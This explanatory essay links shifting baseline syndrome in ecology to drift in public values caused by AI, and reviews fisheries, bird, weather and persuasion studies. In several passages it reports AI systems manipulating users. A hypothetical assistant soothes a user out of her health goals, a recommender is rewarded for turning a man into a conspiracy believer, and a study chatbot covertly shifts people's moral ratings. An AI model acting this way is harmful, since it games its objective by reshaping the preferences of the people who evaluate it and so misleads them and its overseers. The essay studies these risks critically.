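# Shifting Baseline Syndrome in Ecology as an Analogy for Drifting Public Values

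## Shifting baseline syndrome and the question it raises about values

Shifting baseline syndrome is the gradual change in what people accept as the normal state of something, as memory, experience or knowledge of its earlier state fades. A baseline is the state against which people measure change. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named the syndrome in 1995 to explain why his profession kept underestimating the decline of fish stocks. Other authors had cited his one-page essay 1,560 times by March 2023, according to *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023).

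Pauly was writing about fish, but the same problem can arise wherever people judge a slow change by what they remember. Public values, meaning the distribution across a population of what people hold to be good, right or important, can also change slowly. Artificial intelligence is a new reason to track them. Developers consult the public about how AI systems should behave, and the public then uses those systems to write, learn and ask for advice. Finding out whether AI has changed public values requires an earlier state to compare them with. Fisheries scientists, restoration ecologists and climate negotiators have all had to choose such a baseline for systems that had changed before they began.

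### Pauly's essay and its evidence

In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about “shifting baselines syndrome”* (2017), Pauly recalled that he wrote the essay because the editor of *Trends in Ecology and Evolution* wanted something to fill a page after another contributor failed to deliver. He quickly wrote down what was in his head at the time.

Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the size of the stocks and the mix of species at the start of their careers as the baseline, and judges later changes against it. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk, and the smaller stocks become the new baseline. Each scientist may measure a real decline correctly, but from a starting point that is too recent. The profession therefore gets used to the slow disappearance of species, underestimates the losses from overfishing,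 and sets its targets for rebuilding stocks too low.

Pauly gave two pieces of evidence. In the 1920s, a colleague's grandfather fished for mackerel in the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, and was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his nets, because there was no market for them. By the 1990s the species had all but vanished from the region, so a biologist who began work then would have had little reason to think of tuna as a local fish. Pauly also cited the writer Farley Mowat, who inferred that the biomass (total living weight) of fish and other exploited animals off Atlantic Canada had fallen below 10% of its level two centuries earlier.

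Pauly complained that fisheries scientists had no way to use such reports and dismissed them as anecdotes. He still thought so in 2017, when he told Oceana that these reports "are data." He said that astronomers will use the position of a star or an eclipse from an old Sumerian or Chinese document, while fisheries scientists refuse a record of a fish bigger than any caught today.

The two examples are weak support for a syndrome, though, because they are evidence about fish, not about what fisheries scientists believed. For that half of the argument Pauly relied on his knowledge of the profession, and ecologists have since tried to test it directly. Alleway and colleagues found a much older observation that comes closer, in a 1903 report by H. C. Dannevig, who supervised fisheries investigations in Australia. Fishers had said whether they thought the supply of Murray cod was the same as before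 or falling off, and Dannevig noticed that opinion changed with "remarkable evenness" from the younger to the older. He took this as a sign of how the supply was "drifting".

### Children in a polluted city

Peter Kahn and Batya Friedman reached a similar idea in the same year by studying children. For *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community* (1995), they interviewed 72 first, third and fifth graders about nature and pollution. Most thought that polluting a waterway violated a moral obligation. Kahn later recalled in *Environmental Amnesia* that two-thirds said they knew about air and water pollution, and that they could often explain both well.

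*The Environmental Commons in Urban Communities* summarizes Kahn's interviews with children in Houston, Texas. The children knew in the abstract that pollution is bad, yet many did not notice the pollution where they lived. Kahn's explanation was that degraded surroundings had become normal to them, which he called environmental generational amnesia. In *Reflections on: The Importance of Children Interacting with Big Nature* (2026), he describes it as a repeating process in which each generation of children encounters a more damaged natural world than the last and treats it as normal. More broadly, generational amnesia means that younger people do not know about past conditions because older people did not pass on their experience.

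Kahn and Friedman interviewed one generation at one time, so the claim about a sequence of generations is Kahn's inference. But their interviews add a moral standard to the kind of error Pauly described. Pauly's subjects were trained experts with data, and they misjudged a quantity. The Houston children, by Kahn's account, still believed that pollution was wrong but did not see that the air and water around them fell short of that standard. A change in what people value is harder to detect than a change in what they notice, because it also alters the standard they judge by.

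### How small losses add up

If a stock starts at 100 units and loses 20% of its size with each generation of scientists, 100 × 0.8ⁿ units remain after *n* generations.

| Generation | Stock at start of career | Stock at end of career | Loss against own baseline | Loss against the original 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 80 | 64 | 20% | 36% |
| 3 | 64 | 51 | 20% | 49% |
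| 4 | 51 | 41 | 20% | 59% |
| 5 | 41 | 33 | 20% | 67% |

After five generations, two-thirds of the stock is gone, but no generation has seen more than a fifth of its own baseline disappear. The decline even seems to slow, because the loss falls from 20 units in the first generation to about 8 in the fifth.

The choice of baseline also determines whether anybody acts. Suppose a regulator will close the fishery once the stock has lost half its size. The fishery would close during the fourth generation if the loss were measured against the original 100, but never if it were measured against the start of each career. The same arithmetic applies to growth. A stock that grew by 20% per generation would reach 249 after five generations, but each generation would report a modest improvement.

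### Privacy, politics and offices

Writers outside ecology have borrowed the concept, most often to discuss privacy. A columnist in The Tech (2010), MIT's student newspaper, used it to explain why people who grew up with almost no privacy were more relaxed about personal information than earlier generations.

The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan developed the comparison in *Online Privacy and Overfishing* (2024). Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers using its AI tools, which implied that it was watching its users. Some people objected to calling this "spying" because everyone expects a cloud provider to monitor its service. Schneier and Raghavan saw that objection as a symptom of a shifted baseline. They wrote that certain fish populations have fallen by 80% from a level that was itself 80% below an earlier one, and so on; three such falls leave less than 1% of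 the original population. They argued that expectations of privacy have dropped in a similar way, but offered no measurements of that decline.

Monbiot told Oceana that he uses shifting baseline syndrome to explain why people put up with tyranny and the erosion of democracy, because they normalise whatever surrounds them. *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles* (Bate and Lloyd, 2026) describes a similar process in offices, though it doesn't discuss fisheries. When a manager lets a generative AI system draft performance feedback, the prose gets smoother, but it becomes harder to tell whose judgement the feedback expresses. After enough small changes like this, a workplace has a new normal that nobody consciously chose. Bate and Lloyd call this value drift. For a whole population, value drift is a change in public values over time, for better or worse.

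Schneier and Raghavan point out that in the United States the right to privacy depends on whether a person has a "reasonable expectation of privacy". As people get used to surveillance, the legal standard that would have restrained it therefore weakens. This connection between what is under pressure and the standard for judging that pressure is especially relevant to AI.

### A target that the AI can move

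Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. The alignment target is the set of values, preferences or instructions that developers build a system to serve, and some developers now draw part of that target from the public. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI showed about 1,000 people in 19 countries prompts on which opinions differ and asked them to rank four possible answers to each. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time on average. OpenAI made some changes to the Spec where they disagreed, and in *Our approach to the Model Spec* it describes the Spec as evolving with users' preferences and public feedback.

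Suppose a second survey, some years later, found 90% agreement. OpenAI might have improved the Spec, or the public, after years of using models trained to follow it, might have come to like the sort of answer those models give. Either change could produce the same percentage. OpenAI lists as a limitation of its study that its methods do not yet capture how principles shift over time.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls the second possibility "performative target shift", in which an AI system's actions influence the preferences and values that people later use to evaluate it. His example is a population that deals with AI systems so much that it grows more willing to let them act on their own. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, the definition cannot distinguish a system that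 respects their agency from one that is rated well because it shapes what they want.

An AI assistant can change a person's values without anyone intending it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat better. Alice ends up routinely eating badly and is truly content. The assistant is aligned with her final preferences, but the outcome is horrifying by her initial ones.

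A second example from the same paper quantifies the incentive. A system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first exposure −100, judging it by his original preferences, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later exposure +100. If the system's objective is to maximise the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time, the best policy over any run longer than two steps is to show him conspiracy theories at every step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time implicitly have an objective of this form.

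A close match between an AI assistant and a person's values doesn't show how much the assistant learned those values and how much it changed them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, illustrates this with a model that represents the person's values as a point V and the assistant's picture of them as a point M. The alignment error is the distance between the two. At each step, M moves towards V by a fraction λ of the gap because the assistant is learning, and V moves towards M by a fraction α because the assistant influences the person. If nothing else acts on the person, the gap shrinks by the fraction α + λ each step, and the person's movement accounts for α/(α + λ) of that reduction. The paper sets both fractions to 0.1 by default, so half of the improvement in alignment comes from the change in the person's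 values.

The full model adds a third point, E, for the values that would serve the person best in present conditions. Let E drift by a distance *v* each step, and let the person adapt to it at a rate *w*. Tomašev and colleagues derive where the system settles:

- the alignment error is *v*/λ, whatever the strength of the AI's influence;
- the person's distance from E is *v*(α + λ)/(λ*w*), which grows with that influence.

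With their default values for λ and *w* (0.1 and 0.05), the alignment error is always ten steps' worth of drift. The person trails E by 20 steps when the AI has no influence, by 40 when α is 0.1 and by 120 when α is 0.5. They call this a trust trap, in which people keep using an assistant because it matches them, while both fall behind their surroundings. In this version the AI holds people back instead of leading them somewhere new, and the alignment error does not measure this either. These results follow from equations, and how much AI changes the values of actual people is an empirical question. The model also assumes that a point such as E exists, which is a large assumption about values.

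### The fishery and the public, part by part

No scholarly work appears to set out the comparison between a fishery and an alignment target in full, so the pairings below are inference.

| In the fishery | For public values | Is there an obvious counterpart? |
|---|---|---|
| The stock | What a population holds to be good, right or important | Yes, though a stock has a size and values do not |
| Fishing pressure | The influence of AI systems on what people value | Partly: other influences act at the same time, and nobody can weigh the catch |
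| The observers | Researchers, developers and the public itself | Yes, but these observers hold the values they are judging |
| Catch records | Repeated opinion surveys | Yes for recent decades; before that, only proxy records (indirect evidence such as laws and letters) |
| The rebuilding target | The alignment target | Yes |
| The unfished state | Values before any AI influence | No |

The rebuilding target has a row in the table because that is where a shifted baseline becomes policy. The United States requires managers to rebuild depleted stocks, and Pauly complained to Oceana that they usually take the 1980s as the baseline, when huge foreign fleets were fishing off the American coast and some stocks had already collapsed. A developer who trains an AI system on a survey of today's public does something similar if AI has already changed people's answers. But in Pauly's account the fishing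 fleet plays no part in making the scientists forget, whereas an AI system influences the people whose answers set its target. Bob's case shows that training can reward the system for this influence.

Another difference between the two cases is that people assess a change in their own society's values using the values that have changed. A fisheries scientist with a shifted baseline can still count the fish correctly, because the number of fish doesn't depend on her expectations.

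Only the last row lacks an obvious counterpart. Before people fished a given sea, it held a definite quantity of fish, even if nobody recorded it. The nearest equivalent for values is a date, such as the last year before chatbots came into wide use, but by then schools, churches, advertisers and recommender systems had long been shaping public values.

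## How ecologists show that people have forgotten an earlier state

To test Pauly's idea, researchers need separate evidence of what happened to the environment and of what people believe happened. Papworth, Rist and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, worked out how to compare the two.

### Papworth's test

The test starts with two conditions:

1. The environment must really have changed. If the number of sparrows in a village has stayed level for 20 years, nobody there can have forgotten a time of plenty, however much old and young disagree.
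2. The changes that people report must agree with independent data, such as bird counts or catch records. Otherwise a researcher may mistake a false memory for a true one.

If both conditions hold, the researcher compares people's answers. If older and younger people answer differently, that points to generational amnesia. If people who lived through the change believe things were always as they are now, they may have personal amnesia. Papworth and colleagues also named the other combinations of change and belief.

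| What happened | What people believe | Name |
|---|---|---|
| The environment changed | Older people know about the change and younger people don't | Generational amnesia |
| The environment changed | People who lived through the change think the past was like the present | Personal amnesia |
| The environment changed | People haven't noticed, and describe the present as it used to be | Change blindness |
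| The environment stayed the same | People remember a change | Memory illusion |
| The environment stayed the same | People remember no change | Accurate static perception |

Suppose a village had 100 sparrows in 2000 and has 40 today. A 20-year-old who thinks 40 is the usual number shows generational amnesia if her older neighbours remember 100. A 60-year-old who says there were always about 40 shows personal amnesia, while one who says there are still about 100 shows change blindness. Both 60-year-olds would say no if an interviewer asked whether the number had changed, so the interviewer has to ask about the past and the present separately.

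People who say that bird numbers have not changed may be right, and only bird counts can show whether they are. The counts are just as important when people say that numbers have fallen, because older villagers may remember more sparrows than there ever were. People who complain that morals used to be better may also be misremembering the past.

### Fishers in Mexico and villagers in Yorkshire

A 2005 survey of 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California was an early attempt to measure the syndrome. Fish populations there had declined steeply over the previous 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, although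 people who had caught them were still alive.

These differences are large, but they do not meet Papworth's test. The researchers compared fishers with one another but did not check each account against independent counts for the species and sites it mentioned, so they could not tell an old fisher's exaggeration from an accurate memory.

Old and young fishers would give different answers even if everybody remembered perfectly, because old fishers have had more time to watch species decline. More time at sea also tends to produce larger record catches, since the best of 10,000 days will usually beat the best of 1,000 even if fish are as plentiful as ever. This is unlikely to explain the whole 25-fold gap, but it could explain part of it. The better evidence of forgetting is that young fishers didn't know large fish had been common before they started work.

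*Fishers' knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea* reports similar results. Novices listed an average of 2.5 commercial species as depleted, experienced fishers 3.7 and veterans 5.4. For seabed invertebrates, such as starfish and sponges, the averages were 0.6, 3.1 and 3.9. Every veteran named at least one seabed species that had declined, but 46% of novices and 40% of experienced fishers thought none had. Years of experience accounted for only about 17% of the variation between fishers, so people with equally long careers still gave very different answers.

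Catch records can help check such accounts. *Telling the same story* compared what fishers in an old Brazilian fishing village knew with data on the fish that boats had landed there. Both sources showed that large, valuable species such as the dusky grouper had declined, and that fishers had replaced them with cheaper, more abundant ones. The average position of the catch in the food chain, a common summary statistic, had not fallen even though the species had changed. An average score in an opinion survey could likewise stay level while one value replaced another.

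Papworth and colleagues applied their own test to birds by surveying 50 people in Yorkshire, in northern England. They compared people's beliefs about which birds were common, past and present, with independent data on bird populations. Of those surveyed, 36% had a static view, meaning they thought the birds common today had also been common in the past. Since the bird populations had changed, this is evidence of personal amnesia, which the Mexican survey was not designed to detect.

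The Yorkshire survey included only 50 people, so the margin of error on that 36% is about 13 percentage points either way. Jones, Turvey and colleagues later compared the British public's beliefs about birds with monitoring data and found that younger people knew less about past conditions (*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, 2020).

### What 73 studies found

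Soga and Gaston (2024) provide the broadest evidence in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*. They found 73 quantitative studies, with 77 separate measures from 30 countries, that related people's age or experience to their view of environmental conditions. Some researchers had asked people what conditions they considered normal or healthy. Others had asked how much conditions had changed, which is a less direct measure of people's baselines.

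The studies differed too much for Soga and Gaston to average their results, so they counted how many measures supported each side. A measure with several results counted for one side only when more than 70% of them supported that side.

| Subject | Older people hold the higher baseline | Unclear or conflicting | Younger people hold the higher baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 24 | 11 | 7 | 42 |
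| Resource depletion, mainly fisheries | 22 | 0 | 1 | 23 |
| Environmental degradation | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Biodiversity loss | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 55 | 13 | 9 | 77 |

Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction (86%), or 71% of all 77 measures. If age made no difference, the clear measures should split about evenly, and a split this lopsided would occur less than one time in a thousand.

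The result was almost unanimous for resource depletion but much weaker for climate change, where 24 of 42 measures were in the expected direction. To explain the difference, Soga and Gaston suggest that fish stocks have fallen sharply, and that people in poorer countries may watch the climate closely because their crops depend on it. They also suspect publication bias, because fisheries researchers have often looked specifically for differences by age or experience and may not have published the studies that found none. If so, 22 out of 23 overstates how common the effect is among fishers.

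Vote counting also ignores how large each difference is and how well the researchers measured it. The review accepted any study with more than ten participants, and a survey of a dozen people counted as much as a survey of a thousand. The studies scored an average of 2.0 out of 5 for quality, and only half considered another factor, such as gender, that might explain the difference between age groups. The size of the effect also varied widely. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who thought their water had become worse or scarcer was over 70% lower among younger generations than among older ones, while other researchers found almost no difference.

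All 73 studies compared people of different ages at a single time. A 65-year-old and a 25-year-old differ in schooling, work and time spent outdoors, as well as in what they remember of the local river. To show that a population's baseline is falling, researchers would have to ask it the same questions again years later, and Soga and Gaston found no study that had done this. For the same reason, a gap between young and old AI users would be weak evidence of value drift.

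Most of the studies also lacked the historical data that would reveal a memory illusion. Soga and Gaston think such illusions had little effect on their result, because nearly all the researchers worked in places where the environment was deteriorating. That satisfies Papworth's first condition but not the second, since older people can be right that fishing has got worse but wrong about how much.

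In their review, Soga and Gaston left out studies that measured only people's support for environmental action, because they wanted to separate what people think is normal from what they care about. This exclusion is important for the comparison with public values, where what people care about may itself have changed.

### How quickly the weather becomes normal

People's sense of what is normal can change within a few years, faster than generations replace each other. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and identified those that contained weather words.

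For each county and each week of the year, the researchers used the average temperature in 1981–1990 as a reference. They estimated how much more people tweeted about the weather when the temperature departed from that reference, and whether the response was weaker in places that had seen similar departures during the previous 15 years. They could make this comparison because warming varied widely between counties and also differed by time of year. They also accounted for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users and lasting differences between counties.

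Moore and colleagues found that people tweeted more about the weather when cold weeks were unusually cold and when hot, humid weeks were unusually hot. But where cold weeks had been 3°C below the reference for more than five years in a row, the cold no longer prompted extra comment. Interest in unusual heat faded even faster, although they had less data on it and their estimate of the rate was less precise. From the cold weeks, they inferred that people judge the temperature against a weighted average of the weather between two and eight years earlier, with the most weight on two to four years earlier.

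Such a short memory can hide a large change. If the temperature rises by *g* degrees a year and the weather in people's baseline is on average *L* years old, the present always seems *g* × *L* degrees warmer than normal. For example, suppose the temperature rises by 0.05°C a year and the baseline gives equal weight to each year from two to eight years ago, so that *L* is five. The weather would always seem 0.25°C warmer than normal, even after 5°C of warming over a century.

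Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions future. Temperatures rose far above the 1981–2010 average during the century, but stayed only slightly above what people would have come to expect. In about a quarter of years, the weather was cooler than people would have expected.

People might stop mentioning unusual weather because they have adapted to it and no longer suffer from it, or because they have come to expect it but suffer just as much. To find out which, Moore and colleagues used two programs that score the emotional tone of text to measure the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Unusual cold and unusual humid heat made people's tweets more negative, and this effect persisted after five to ten years of repeated exposure, long after people had stopped commenting on the temperature. If people had adapted, their mood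 should have recovered too, so they had come to expect the weather but were still unhappy with it.

The finding depends on not detecting a recovery in mood, so the study could have missed a small one. The researchers also studied only ordinary temperatures, and they suggest that people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods or wildfires. More importantly, tweets show what people think is worth mentioning, not what they remember. Someone who no longer comments on a hot week might still recall cooler summers if an interviewer asked. The study is therefore good evidence that people come to treat extreme weather as normal, but it doesn't show the amnesia that Papworth's test is designed to detect.

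The method works because mood is a measure of harm that doesn't depend on what people consider normal. There may be no such independent measure for values. Alice, the hypothetical user whose AI assistant soothed her until she gave up eating well, became truly content. Researchers studying her mood would have concluded that she had adapted successfully.

### Whether contact with nature helps people notice

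Soga and Gaston (2018) named three causes of the syndrome, which are a lack of historical data, a loss of familiarity with the natural world, and a loss of contact with nature. If people forget because they spend too little time in nature, more contact should help. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, examined the effect of contact in Qunli New Town, a district of Harbin in northeastern China. They interviewed 42 residents in depth, then surveyed 1,018 people online and compared their answers with measurements of the local environment.

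In most cases, people with more direct contact with nature did not understand the changes around them any better. People tended to understand more if they were interested in local nature and spent longer there on each visit. Those who relied on television and other media for environmental information were more often wrong. Some of the errors were omissions, and others were false beliefs. Gao and colleagues checked perceptions against measurements for about twenty times as many people as the Yorkshire survey did. But they studied only one district, and because they found associations, they can't tell whether longer visits teach people to notice change or observant people stay longer.

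People can also learn about the past from each other. *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome* (Da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) compares two rural communities in northeastern Brazil, one beside a degraded forest and one beside a forest that a sugar company protects. The researchers asked residents whether ten native medicinal trees and shrubs had become more or less available since their childhood or first contact with the plants. Perceptions of change were fairly stable across age groups, although the researchers had expected young and old to disagree more beside the degraded forest. They also mapped who had learned about the plants and who had taught others, and found that this exchange of knowledge was potentially more resilient beside the protected forest.

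This result is a counterexample to the idea that environmental damage automatically makes young people forget. But the researchers had no counts of the ten plants over the same period, so they couldn't check whether the residents were right. The generations may have agreed because older people had passed on accurate knowledge, or because everyone had made the same mistake. The study also covered only one community beside each kind of forest, so other differences between the two places could also explain the results.

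### Baselines in policy and law

An organisation can build a shifted baseline into its rules even if some of its staff know the history. Gilchrist, Glentworth and Thornhill (2025), in *Recovering what?*, call this institutional shifting baseline syndrome, to distinguish it from the personal kind. It occurs when governments write degraded conditions into policy and law as the standard to protect or restore.

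One example is the Dogger Bank, an underwater hill of 17,600 square kilometres in the North Sea that people have exploited since before the 16th century. Plumeridge and Roberts (2017), in *Conservation targets in marine protected area management suffer from shifting baseline syndrome*, point out that officials nevertheless used recent survey data to set conservation objectives for the British part. Whitehead and Hare (2025), in *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, add that in 2012 the Joint Nature Conservation Committee, which advises the British government, relied on data from the previous ten years. This left out two centuries of losses, and the objectives did not consider restoring the bank's fish communities.

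A target can sound ambitious and still have a poor baseline. Britain's Environment Act of 2021 aims to stop the decline of species by 2030, and then to increase their abundance by 10% by 2042. The increase is measured from the 2030 level, after several more years of possible decline. For example, if an index of abundance fell from 100 in 2022 to 92 in 2030, a 10% increase would bring it to about 101. Gilchrist and colleagues cite an analysis which concluded that the target would bring only minimal gains over 2022.

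Gilchrist and colleagues argue that institutional and personal baselines reinforce each other in Britain's national parks. Centuries of grazing, burning and cutting have shaped the parks' heather moorland, and managers preserve it as part of the historic landscape. Visitors then take it for wild nature. In one survey in the Peak District, 75% of visitors gave the "naturalness" of the moors as a key reason for coming. Gilchrist and colleagues suggest that people who are used to simplified landscapes may reject wilder ones, and cite opposition in the Lake District to planting more trees.

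A degraded environment can mislead scientists about what a species needs, as well as how common it once was. Ecologists thought nightingales and purple emperor butterflies needed dense woodland. Then the Knepp Estate in southern England let large grazing animals roam freely. The grazing animals created a mixture of pasture, scrub and trees, and the populations of both species surged. Ecologists may previously have studied the two species in places where they could merely survive.

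These cases show that institutions use recent baselines, but not that anyone has forgotten an earlier state. Officials could know that the Dogger Bank once had far more fish and still prefer recent surveys because those are more complete or easier to defend in a dispute. Researchers have to ask the people who set the targets whether they knew about the earlier state.

In *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?* (2021), Jones, Turvey and Papworth examined perceptions of bird population targets in UK nature reserves. If managers inherit ever lower baselines, those with less experience should favour lower targets, but the researchers found no significant effect of experience. Soga and Gaston cite the study as an exception to the claim that the syndrome leads managers to set unambitious goals. A study of this kind can miss a small effect, however, and shared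 records may give new and experienced managers the same baseline. Their targets would then be consistent, but still too low if the records began after most of the birds had gone.

### When nature recovers

People can also misjudge an improvement. Roman, Dunphy-Daly and colleagues (2015) discussed animals whose numbers have recovered after a long absence in *Lifting baselines to address the consequences of conservation success*. Someone who grew up without seals on the local beach may see their return as an invasion, even if seals lived there for thousands of years. The person's baseline has stayed low while the seal population has recovered. A public used to constant surveillance might find a restored right to privacy equally strange.

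Children who grow up with the seals should in time have a higher baseline than their parents. Soga and Gaston found that younger people held the higher baseline in only 9 of their 77 measures, and most of those 9 differences were not statistically significant. But nearly all the studies came from places where conditions were getting worse, and there a higher baseline among younger people would be surprising. The review therefore provides little evidence about how often baselines rise when conditions improve.

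A long absence can also leave people with an imagined version of what they have lost. Lynx and wolves have been missing from Scotland for at least three hundred years, and Whitehead and Hare argue that two opposing stories have replaced any experience of living with them. One is a romantic story in which the animals would control Scotland's deer and restore its landscapes, and the other is a cynical story in which they would destroy livestock farming and rural culture. Whitehead and Hare think both are exaggerated. They doubt that the animals would control the deer, but they expect that farmers would need costly measures to protect their sheep.

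Research from Spain has been used to support this explanation. In areas where wolves had disappeared, most people wanted either to reduce human activity so that wolves could flourish or to control wolves to protect traditional farming. Where wolves had always been present, residents, including shepherds, more often wanted to share fairly the costs and benefits of living with them. The areas may differ in other ways that affect these opinions, but the pattern suggests that losing direct experience of wolves can change what people want as well as what they remember.

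## What AI has been shown to do to people's values

Papworth's first condition, that the thing itself must have changed, also applies to values. Showing that AI caused the change requires ruling out other explanations. If a country's values shifted over the past few years, a pandemic, a war or a new generation of adults could explain it as well as chatbots could. Experiments can separate AI's effect from these other causes because researchers decide who talks to an AI and who does something else. So far, experiments show that a few minutes of conversation with an AI can change what people say they value, but how long the effect lasts is much less certain.

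### Five minutes on a moral question

For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the wrongs, the chatbot tried to change the rating without saying so, arguing for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated the same wrong again after each conversation, and 47 of them rated the wrongs once more 14 to 16 days later.

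When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though only 26 of the 47 participants had given a rating low enough to count. With the harmless chats, the averages at the same three points were 5.58, 5.55 and 5.38. The chatbot had less effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoer, where the overall shift was small at first and had disappeared by the follow-up.

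The two-week result is hard to interpret because the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time (regression to the mean). The steady average after the harmless chats doesn't rule this out, because high ratings drifting down could cancel out low ratings drifting up.

To check, Teng and colleagues split the ratings from the harmless chats at 5. Immediately after the conversations, only the ratings that the chatbot had argued about had moved significantly, which is good evidence of a short-term effect. Over the next two weeks, high ratings from the harmless chats fell significantly, while high ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The effect of persuasion is the gap between these two groups of ratings, and that gap narrowed, although the researchers interpreted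 the results as lasting persuasion.

Their overall index of persuasion has a related flaw. If a rating drifts from 8 to 7 on its own, the index records +0.125 if the chatbot had argued for leniency and −0.125 if it had talked about pets. Drift alone can therefore make the persuasive chats look more effective. The experiment gives solid evidence of a shift that lasts minutes, but weaker evidence that it lasts two weeks.

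### Ten minutes on somebody else's dilemma

A value usually means the importance someone gives to success, loyalty or tradition across many situations, which is broader than a verdict on one manager. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured these broader values in 200 American adults. Participants wrote advice on three real dilemmas. In one, a person has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner is happy. After writing each piece of advice, participants completed part of a standard questionnaire, rating how much various people resembled them from 1 to 6.

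The questionnaire is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory that values form a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Rahman and colleagues divided the circle into two halves, personal focus (values such as independence, achievement and power) and social focus (values such as security, tradition and care for others). Their main measure was the average score for personal focus minus the average score for social focus.

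Only the second dilemma involved AI: 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about it for up to ten minutes, while the remaining 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without promoting any value or recommending a choice. Even so, the people who talked to them moved towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers did, a small to medium effect (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the effect came from a rise in the importance of achievement and power, and concern for others fell little in absolute terms.

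The shift had disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI in about six minutes. On that dilemma, the three chatbot groups differed from the readers by −0.06 to +0.08 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

Conversation also took nearly four minutes longer than reading, so part of the effect may come from spending more time on the dilemma. A talk with a friend might have produced that part too.

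### Why one shift seemed to last and the other faded

The Hong Kong chatbot argued for a conclusion, and a participant who accepted an argument could remember it two weeks later. The American participants received help with their thinking but no conclusion to remember. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the conversation temporarily made people more aware of certain values without changing the deeper order of their priorities. They cite research showing that recently activated ideas influence judgement, but that this influence fades.

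The follow-ups also differed in what they tested. Teng's participants judged the same eight wrongs each time, so a shift would show up if they simply kept their earlier verdicts. Rahman's participants faced a new dilemma and new questionnaire items, so a shift had to carry over to a new situation to be detected. A change in values should carry over in this way, so Rahman's American study was the more relevant test, and the effect did not appear in its follow-up.

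The studies also used different comparison groups. One group read about the same dilemma that the other participants discussed, while the other chatted about pets instead of discussing a moral wrong. The pets conversation is a looser comparison, which leaves more room for a difference to appear. Regression to the mean may also have inflated the Hong Kong result at two weeks.

Because the two experiments differ in all these ways, nobody can say which difference matters most. It would help to ask Teng's participants about a new case of favouritism after two weeks, and to ask Rahman's participants to return to their original dilemma. Changes in value priorities can last longer than a few minutes. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, designed to change people's values without AI, whose effect was still detectable four weeks later.

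A temporary shift in values can still affect what someone does. People often consult a chatbot while making a decision, and the values active at that moment best predict what they will choose. Someone could accept a job in another city while the shift lasts, then return to her old priorities before she moves.

### Opinions on policy

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions about policy, not values. A chatbot might persuade someone to support a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) by convincing her that it would cost less than she thought, without changing her values. But the policy experiments are larger than the two on values and followed people for longer, so they are the best available guide to how much of a laboratory effect carries over to ordinary life.

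*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, an AI or a human argued for a position on a British policy question by text message, while a control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. In the first two experiments, the AI raised agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, raised it by about 8.

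The AI seems to have won because it said more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

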